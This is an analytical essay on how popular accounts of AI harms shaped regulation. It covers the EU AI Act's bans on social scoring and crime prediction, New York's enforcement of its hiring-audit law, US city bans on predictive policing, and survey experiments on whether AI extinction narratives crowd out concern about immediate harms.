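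The examples support the claim that Europe already scored people, but the argument for banning every score is weaker. If a hospital uses a score to decide which patient most urgently needs a bed, the other patients have to wait. Banning scores would not create more beds, so the hospital would still have to decide who waits on some other basis.

Genicot thinks the final ban could be useful because its wording is so broad. He finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of a person that would not count as a "social score" under the first condition. For example, a bank that rates customers by income and age is evaluating people on personal characteristics. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on whether the contexts are related and the treatment is proportionate, and both are matters of degree.

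Suppose a bank finds that people who apply for loans at three in the morning are less likely to repay them. The time of an application is then statistically related to credit, but the article doesn't settle whether a bank should be allowed to use it. The Commission repeatedly calls for a "case-by-case" assessment. China's catalogue is clearer on this point, since it lists the types of record that agencies may use and the penalties they may impose.

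The guidelines' support for Genicot's reading is not fully independent. He sent a draft of his article to the Commission team writing the guidelines, and he reports that some of his statements appear in them directly.

One reply to Brussee is that a ban can be worth having even if nobody is doing what it forbids. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2021 article *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* accepts that many people in the West misunderstand the Chinese system, but defends the ban on other grounds. It argues that a government that rates its citizens' general virtue can easily slip political loyalty into the score, has a reason to watch ever more of their private lives, and patronises them even if it never abuses the system. These objections are based on values, so correcting the facts about China would not remove them.

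The article also calls a general score a "natural endpoint" of the Chinese experiment. That prediction looks weak, because the central government later banned punishments for low scores in the city schemes and limited what agencies may record. The article's other example is Peeple, a Canadian app that let users rate people they knew without their consent. The company weakened the app after a public outcry, so no ban was needed.

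The ban probably took little time away from other legislative work, since Genicot notes that legislators debated it less than other banned practices, such as live facial recognition. Complying with it may take more effort, because the Commission expects companies and agencies to show that their scores are legitimate, and the vague wording makes this difficult. As of March 2026, though, no authority had announced any action under the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

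The redrafting is a better answer to the "thin air" objection because it produced a rule that can apply to European practice, whatever legislators believed when they started. The guidelines give ten main examples of banned social scoring, and only two, the town and the all-seeing government, resemble the popular account of China. The other eight are about matters such as tax inspections, job support, student housing grants, life insurance and home loans.

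It is less certain how much the rule adds, because other laws had already stopped some of these systems. Poland ended a program that profiled unemployed people after a court ruled it unconstitutional, and a Dutch court found SyRI unlawful in 2020. The EU's data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that used medical certificates and facts such as the parents' occupations to pick out children who might need medical or social help. It tended to label poor families' children as at risk. Criticism of this helped bring about a French ban on purely automated decisions in 1978, which EU law later adopted. The French legislators were reacting to a system in their own country, and they could find out how it worked.

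The data protection rule has exceptions, for example if a person gives explicit consent or a national law authorises the decision. The ban on social scoring lists no exceptions. This absence could make the ban stronger in court, although a recital states that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

The AI Act also bans a practice close to the popular account of predictive policing. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban. *AIA in-depth #2*, ALLAI's report on the proposal, lists only manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and biometric identification by police as banned practices. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that would have covered predictions based on profiling, location or past crimes. The final ban, in Article 5(1)(d), is narrower.

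The EU AI Act forbids AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone. The reason given in the recitals is that people should be judged on what they have actually done.

Suppose police software marks a man called Erik as a likely burglar because of his age, his debts and the street he lives on. That use is banned. But if a witness saw Erik climbing out of a window and the police found stolen goods in his car, a detective may use AI to help assess whether he was involved. This use is high-risk but legal, because the suspicion already rests on facts that anyone can check and that link him directly to a crime.

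Place-based forecasting mostly falls outside the ban because it does not assess people. PredPol, for example, ranked blocks, not residents. The ban could apply if the police used a block's forecast to rate the people who live there, since the recitals list place of residence among the characteristics that can't by themselves justify a prediction.

Lists of people are harder to judge. The first version of Chicago's list estimated who might become a homicide victim rather than who might kill, so it would not meet the definition. The AI Act classifies police tools that predict victims as high-risk. Pasco County's list of expected offenders would be closer to the ban. The sheriff might reply that the list was not based "solely" on profiling because many people on it had been arrested before. The Commission's guidelines require anything beyond profiling to be "real, substantial and meaningful",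 but don't settle whether an old arrest is enough to predict a new crime.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a police department uses AI to estimate whether children will commit violent or property crimes, partly from the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends, and then monitors the children. The Commission considers this likely to be illegal. The example closely resembles what happened to children in Amsterdam, but the ban would not cover the many names that officials put on Amsterdam's list without AI.

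The popular account and the ban both focus on predictions about individuals. That focus may be reasonable, since errors about people usually do more harm than errors about places. But the ban is narrow, and it leaves to other laws the pattern in PredPol's leaked maps, which showed more predictions for Black and Latino areas. The member governments' draft of November 2021 also removed police "crime analytics" from the high-risk list, and the final list doesn't include it.

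### Social scoring in other laws

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It states that AI systems should not be used "for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Germany and Italy had proposed the words on social scoring with China in mind. China joined the agreement anyway, presumably because it did not regard its own system as social scoring. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't define social scoring, so each government can decide that the term doesn't apply to its own systems.

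Two months earlier, the United States and the EU had said in a joint statement that authoritarian governments were testing social scoring systems as a means of social control. The statement did not name China, but most readers would have understood it to mean China.

Texas used much of the EU's wording in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which it passed in 2025. The law forbids government bodies to use AI to give people a social score that leads to "detrimental or unfavorable treatment" in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour, or that infringes constitutional or other legal rights. Unlike the EU's ban, the Texas ban does not cover private companies, so it would not apply to a private landlord who misuses a credit score. Its scope is close to that of the Commission's first draft.

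A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would stop public authorities from using a universal score to decide unfairly or disproportionately who gets goods, services and public programmes. The word "universal" keeps the idea of a single score for everything, which the EU had dropped.

A 2023 Florida law uses the Chinese term "social credit score" in a different sense. It forbids banks to turn customers away on the basis of a score that takes account of factors such as political opinions, religious beliefs or gun ownership. The law is part of an American argument about whether banks discriminate against conservatives, and it applies whether or not a bank uses AI. The Chinese name makes the practice sound sinister, but a legislator could support the rule without believing anything about China.

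These texts show that the idea spread widely. They are weaker evidence that the false belief spread with it, because legislators often copy each other, and five bans with a common source should not count as five separate mistakes. Texas, for example, may have borrowed the EU's sentence because it was available, and its legislators need not have believed that Chinese citizens have scores.

### Scandals, high-risk uses and companion chatbots

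Boine, who teaches technology law at the European University Institute, argues in the 2026 essay *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses follows the scandals that filled the news between 2016 and 2020. Boine's examples include Amazon's recruitment tool, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. The Commission was preparing its plans in those years, and the finished list includes hiring, public benefits and law enforcement.

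The match is striking, but Boine finds it by comparing the list with the headlines rather than by tracing what the drafters discussed. A bad decision in hiring, welfare or criminal justice can also do a lot of damage, which would explain both the scandals and the rules. Some items on the list have no obvious scandal behind them. For instance, the member governments' draft of November 2021 added digital infrastructure and insurance, and neither appears among Boine's cases.

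If Boine is right, the list also shows that an inaccurate story can lead to a sensible rule. Retellings of the Amazon and Dutch cases often exaggerate what the software did. Boine's own summary, for example, describes the Dutch algorithm as ending families' allowances and making them repay the money. Yet the rules for hiring and welfare software make sense without reference to either case.

She objects mainly to what the stories left out. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the negotiations were well under way, and it did not fit a law about systems with a single purpose. Legislators turned to researchers who feared that ever larger models could become catastrophically dangerous, and added rules for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, on the theory that more computing power makes a model more capable and therefore riskier.

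Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, fit neither set of rules well. They don't decide who gets a job or a loan, and they can run on fairly small models. They are dangerous because of how companies design them to encourage attachment. Boine cites a 14-year-old who took his own life after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI.

The Act partly covers these products. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the Commission's guidelines discuss companions under this heading. A company may make its chatbot humanlike and appealing so that people use it more, but it may not manipulate or deceive them in ways likely to cause serious psychological harm or unhealthy dependency. Chatbots also face transparency rules. Companion apps can avoid the high-risk duties, which would make a company look for dangers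 and reduce them before it sells the product. The ban on manipulation doesn't require that work.

The scandals may not have caused this gap. Boine herself describes an older problem, the Collingridge dilemma, named after a scholar who wrote about it in 1980. Regulators can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they can, the technology is difficult to change. Few people in the Commission could have been worrying about artificial companions in 2020.

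That excuse is weaker for 2023, when legislators reopened the text to deal with ChatGPT. In February of that year, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children, so legislators could have found a warning if they had looked. Boine does not show that anyone proposed high-risk duties for companion apps and lost to people with a more dramatic story. The legislators may not have thought of such duties.

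## Compliance records: what the rules have caught

The rules on social scoring, crime prediction and automated hiring have produced very few cases. There is no known published decision under the EU's bans on social scoring and individual crime prediction, although both took effect in February 2025. New York City's law on hiring software has produced more than a hundred audits but little enforcement. Four American cities were not using predictive policing when they restricted or banned it.

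A lack of cases may mean that the forbidden practice is rare, that nobody is looking for it, or that people stopped because of the rule. Only the first explanation would support the charge that legislators were responding to a myth. The New York law is the best place to start because outsiders have checked both the employers and the agency that enforces it.

### Which tools New York's law covers

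New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion.

An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say that a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer does one of these things:

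- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a different conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

An employer can therefore decide, without anyone's approval, that it is exempt because its recruiters have the final say and treat the score as one factor among several. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law applies to them.

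The case of Maria, the payroll clerk whose application nobody opened because software ranked it 150th, shows how much room for interpretation this leaves. The score determined which applications the recruiter read, so it arguably outweighed everything else at that stage. But the hospital could conclude in private that the ranking only helped to organise the applications, because the recruiter chose six people to interview by reading what they had written, and it could then post nothing.

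The definition fits the popular account of hiring AI better than the documented record. It clearly covers AI that rejects people on its own, but it may miss a ranking that a recruiter works through from the top. Lobbying is a better explanation for this than a mistaken belief about AI. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the city's rule-making, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition and linked lobbying to the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy. Employers had good reason to want a narrow law, whatever the city's politicians believed about AI in hiring.

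### What a bias audit measures

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool advances 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants:

- Impact ratio for men: 30 / 30 = 1
- Impact ratio for women: 20 / 30 = 0.67

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice harms a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. This tool's ratio of 0.67 would fail that test. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool without breaking that law, even though news outlets reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Publishing would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination, and that risk may influence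 the employer more than the fine for not publishing.

Many tools give scores and don't select anybody. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference at the top of the list. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads the 20 applications with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
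| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
| Scored above the median | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Among the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report the 1.00, even though men were three times as likely as women to have their applications read. Gerchick and colleagues argue more generally that the required figures don't represent how employers use the tools. They also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Depending on the race or sex of those applicants, tools that appeared to pass the four-fifths rule could often have failed it.

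### How many employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used scoring software, and others may have decided that their recruiters relied on it too little for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

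Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search was slow because they knew of no public collection kept by the city, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit, or about ten companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent use an applicant tracking system, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the problem because many employers with such a system don't use it to score people. If Fortune 500 companies switched on AI features as often as the employers in the Workday case (112 of about 600), about 90 would be scoring applicants. This estimate is very rough,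 since those employers may not be typical and some large companies may not hire in New York. But it suggests that many of the companies without a published audit don't use AI scoring, though some probably do.

The published audit results look good, but they can't show how fair hiring software is in general. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a poor result could stop using the tool or decide that it had never needed an audit, and in either case the public would not see the figure.

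### An agency that waited for complaints

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the enforcing department, told the city council that her department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to fill that gap.

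Applicants who don't know that software scored them have little reason to complain, and those who suspected it would have had trouble reporting it. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

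The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and where the company had posted the results. Several of these may belong to one company. The department had hardly used its own investigation procedures or the city's technology office, which could have helped with the technical questions.

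All 32 companies had already published an audit, because the department took their names from work by Cornell University and the ACLU. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out the much larger number that had not published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it declined included studying why there were so few complaints and setting up a process to look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

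That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and the law firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in hiring. Levine's early priorities also include hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and prices based on personal data, so the new staff will have other work besides hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

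### Hiring rules in Illinois, Colorado and the EU

Other hiring rules are too new to have much of a record. The oldest, in Illinois, took effect on 1 January 2026. It amended the state's Human Rights Act to require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and to prohibit using it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition goes further than New York's law, which only requires employers to measure discrimination and publish the results.

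Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 but never put it into practice. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is much narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

Human involvement is also in dispute in Colorado, where draft rules say when officials may presume that a tool materially influenced a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the state to narrow that presumption and to allow at least twelve months before the duties begin. The attorney general's department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"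 while companies adapt. If it keeps to that, Colorado will bring few cases in 2027, even if many employers break the rules.

The EU AI Act's duties for hiring software were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, nobody can judge whether the duties work, and European applicants have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

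### The EU's bans on social scoring and crime prediction

The EU's bans took effect in February 2025, but member states had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that enforce them, and fines were not available before then. Denmark was the first country to pass the necessary law, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025).

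Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since completed its first inspections of telemarketing and other industries under the bans (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The agency's responsibilities include the ban on social scoring, but in telemarketing it was more likely to be concerned with manipulation of customers or software that reads employees' emotions. The inspections would not have covered crime prediction, because Denmark made its data protection authority responsible for that ban, as the agency's guide to the banned practices explains.

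In May 2026, Italy's data protection authority issued a formal warning to Myndoor, a start-up whose software analysed workplace chat messages to infer how stressed employees were. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) calls this one of the first European actions to cite both the AI Act and data protection law over a workplace AI product. The warning carried no fine and did not concern social scoring, but it shows that an authority can act on the AI Act when it comes across a specific product.

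There could also be cases the public hasn't heard about. Under a bill in the records of the Danish parliament, the Folketinget, the authority "can" publish its decisions on banned practices but doesn't have to. Agencies may also settle matters informally, by telling a town or company to change its software before anyone makes a formal decision.

### Cities that banned predictive policing

Several American cities restricted predictive policing in 2020 and early 2021. The bans arrived late:

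| City | Restriction | Was the police using forecasts at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, California | Ban, June 2020 | No. It was an early user of PredPol, but its police chief had stopped in 2017 |
| Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | Council approval required, September 2020 | No. The city had already halted a forecasting programme developed with Carnegie Mellon University |
| New Orleans, Louisiana | Ban, December 2020 | No. A programme using Palantir's software to identify people at risk of violence had ended in 2018 |
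| Oakland, California | Ban, January 2021 | No. It had considered buying PredPol but decided against it |

Some programmes were already over when the bans came in, so the bans can't have ended them. Police in Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020 without a ban, citing the cost.

Still, these councils banned a real practice, since police in three of the four cities had used forecasts. A later chief or mayor could have brought the forecasts back. A ban makes that harder, and it does little harm if nobody wants the software.

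It is much less clear what the police used instead. They may have gone back to maps of past crimes or a sergeant's judgement, and chosen many of the same neighbourhoods to patrol. Or they may have bought patrol software that includes a forecast under another name.

Police may not always obey such rules, as a case in New Orleans suggests. The city's 2020 ordinance also banned facial recognition, but in 2022 the council allowed some uses again, with conditions. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that, despite those conditions, officers had received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years. The case did not involve crime forecasting, but until the newspaper investigated, the city's record on facial recognition would also have seemed free of violations.

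### How to find out why there are so few cases

Hiring software vendors already have much of the necessary evidence in their records. Workday and its competitors can presumably see which employers have switched on a scoring feature, and when. If employers turned scoring off for jobs in New York City in mid-2023 but left it on for jobs in New Jersey, the city's audit law probably deterred them. If few employers had it on in either place, there was little to audit. If it stayed on in both places and no audits appeared, employers were either breaking the law or using its definition to avoid audits. An inspector could find out which by watching how recruiters use the scores.

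The city could also inspect a random sample of employers that have posted nothing, which neither the department nor the Comptroller did in their reviews. Only such inspections would show directly how many of the 373 employers with no postings in the study by Wright and colleagues were exempt. Test complaints, like the Comptroller's telephone calls, would show whether the department had become better at receiving real ones.

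A new EU ban may help to explain why there are no cases on social scoring. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). These "nudification" apps certainly exist, and they are easier to find than a score used inside a benefits office. If authorities soon bring cases against the apps but still have none on social scoring, then social scoring is either rare or hard for them to detect. If they bring no cases under either ban, the more likely explanation is that they are doing little enforcement.

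Detecting a banned score requires access to the agencies that might be using one. An authority with the legal power to demand code, data and internal documents could check a sample of benefits offices and police forces and publish all the results, including those where it found no banned score.

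## Survey experiments on whether one story crowds out other concerns

A popular account can misdirect a government only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another. If voters who hear about citizen scores in China worry just as much as before about the software in their own benefits office, the story has not displaced that concern, even if it is false.

Experiments on the public have found little sign that one story about AI crowds out other concerns. In the largest experiment, reading that AI might destroy humanity did not consistently make people less worried about bias or job losses. But no known experiment has tested whether the popular accounts of social credit, predictive policing or hiring software have this effect.

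### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. Two took place in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain.

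Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

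Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read the extinction headlines than among people who had read none:

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
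|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A dash means that the experiment did not include that rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They adjusted because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real.

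The headlines made people more worried about extinction. Five of the six figures for immediate harm are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from it.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). A researcher who had run only that experiment might have reported that extinction stories distract people. The June experiment found no fall, and it is better evidence because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of just one. Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction in their text, which is a little more accurate than their title.

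They also found that people in all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. They conclude that the public worries more about immediate harms. That doesn't quite follow, since people can worry a great deal about a disaster they think is unlikely.

Five headlines add little to years of news, and even the participants who read none had lived through the coverage of 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of slightly more exposure, not the total effect of the coverage. Still, the earlier coverage had probably not pushed immediate harms out of people's minds, because participants rated those harms as the more likely danger.

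A more serious limit is that the ratings didn't force participants to choose between concerns. A participant could give both extinction and bias a nine, but a legislative committee with time for only one hearing has to pick one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar point. It accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

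### Worry that spreads

Worry about one danger from AI may even increase worry about others. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had some of their 2,142 American participants read a short text about AI's electricity use and the resulting carbon emissions. On a scale from −100 to 100, these people rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than people who had read nothing. They also rated its effect on humanity in general 10.5 points lower, although the text was only about the environment. Their support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies was 5.4 points higher.

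Reading a text about AI's environmental benefits did not improve people's view of AI's effect on humanity, but it did make them more willing to pay for a chatbot, even though the text was mainly about saving energy in buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a frightening story about China's social credit scores could make Europeans more suspicious of welfare software at home, and the myth would then increase support for a useful rule, though nobody has tested this.

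The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, once a prominent supporter of the distraction argument, has abandoned it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* as writing "I was wrong about the distraction argument" and saying that he had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared. Narayanan distinguishes distraction in individuals from distraction among the groups that lobby governments. He doesn't think the second kind has happened either, and says that campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

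Mowshowitz agrees about individuals but thinks that campaigns about ethics have hurt campaigns about extinction by making "safety" such an unpopular word in Washington that officials stopped listening to anyone who used it. If he is right, one cause can damage another without competing with it for attention. He and Narayanan are both giving their impressions of American politics, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't confirm or refute.

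### Flattering accounts of social credit

The experiments so far used alarming stories, but a popular account can also make a system look better than it is. Surveys have found that almost 80 percent of people in China support the social credit system, and researchers have tested how people there respond to less flattering information about it.

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) ran an experiment with 750 students at three Chinese universities for *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*. According to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, some students read that the system keeps order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Others read that it can punish a citizen for criticising the government. A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

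Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the system's repressive potential lowered it by 12 percent, to about 6.6, while the text about keeping order did not raise it. The students had probably heard the favourable version many times. Of 646 reports on social credit in three leading state media outlets, only 2.8 percent were negative, and only one sentence in one of them mentioned political repression. Support fell more among students who relied entirely on state media.

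The unflattering text that the students reacted to had some basis in fact. SCCEI reports that the schemes of at least ten local governments included punishments for protesters and petitioners (people who take complaints to higher authorities).

Xu, Kostka and Cao also found, in a national survey of 2,028 internet users, that people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already trust the government may choose to follow state media.

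In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2023) gave 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese framing of the system, and told them that it monitored either financial or social behaviour. Support was lower under the Western framing only among people who were told that the system monitored social behaviour.

People in this experiment seem to have cared about what the system did, not only about how sinister it sounded. Much of the alarm in the popular Western account comes from the claim that the state scores friendships and shopping, but most of the official system deals with debts and compliance. If Western readers react as the Chinese participants did, an accurate description would remove much of their alarm.

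Surveys in China may overstate support for the government. *Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys?* found that more than 90 percent of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but at most 50 to 70 percent did when the method hid each person's answer. Support for social credit may be overstated in the same way. Xu, Kostka and Cao may also have underestimated the fall in that support, because students who have just read that the state punishes critics have a good reason to hide their criticism.

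### Which harms move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people picked mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so the order in the middle depends a good deal on the wording.

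This method can't show crowding out because it forces people to choose. Someone who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling has to pass over the other three, even if they care about all four. The test also measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they went on to sign or write anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action.

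None of the six themes covered welfare software, police forecasting or hiring. The results still suggest a problem for people who campaign on those subjects, because respondents reacted most to dangers they could imagine in their own lives, and few people can picture a benefits office using a risk score.

To mobilise the public, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs do something similar. Trippenbach and colleagues plan to win support with stories about jobs and children, then use it to pass laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. This would fail if concern about one harm crowded out concern about others, so they are assuming that the distraction hypothesis is false.

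### From opinion to action

Stories can change how many people want the government to act, but the effect may be brief. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation.

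Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements had less influence on which policies people wanted. For example, support for constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after every statement, even the optimistic one. A politician who frightens voters about AI may therefore win support for intervention while remaining free to choose the policy.

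About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found that the groups no longer differed. They could have missed a small effect in this smaller sample, and Donald Trump had won the American presidential election in the meantime. But a popular account has an advantage over one statement in a survey, because people hear it repeatedly.

Stated support is also a poor predictor of action. Nearly 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did. The polling company insisted on putting the link at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures, though hardly by enough to explain the whole gap. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most but did not make people more willing to sign.

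### Correcting a false belief

No known experiment has corrected a false belief about a specific AI system and then measured support for a law.

Some experiments come fairly close. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The workers need not have believed anything false before watching. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registry entry for a trial in June 2026, lists support for AI regulation among its outcomes, along with expectations about jobs and income.

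In another field, *When Facts Fail* (Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Germans' views of Chinese investment. Participants guessed, on average, that China accounted for 33 percent of foreign direct investment in Germany. After being told that the figure was about 1 percent, they saw more benefit in Chinese investment but were no more willing to choose it.

An experiment on social credit could be simple. Researchers would ask Europeans whether every Chinese citizen has a social credit score, then tell a random half of them that no national score exists. All participants would then say whether they support the EU's ban on social scoring, and divide 100 imaginary inspectors among social scoring, welfare software and hiring software. If the correction didn't change support for the ban, that support probably came from people's values rather than the myth. If it moved inspectors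 from social scoring to welfare software, that would be direct evidence that the myth had been drawing attention away from welfare software.

### An experiment on legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested stories on lawmakers. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank.

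Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the plain description, about as much as expert information did. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the paper behind the article, describes the recipients as legislative offices, so staff may have made some of the clicks.

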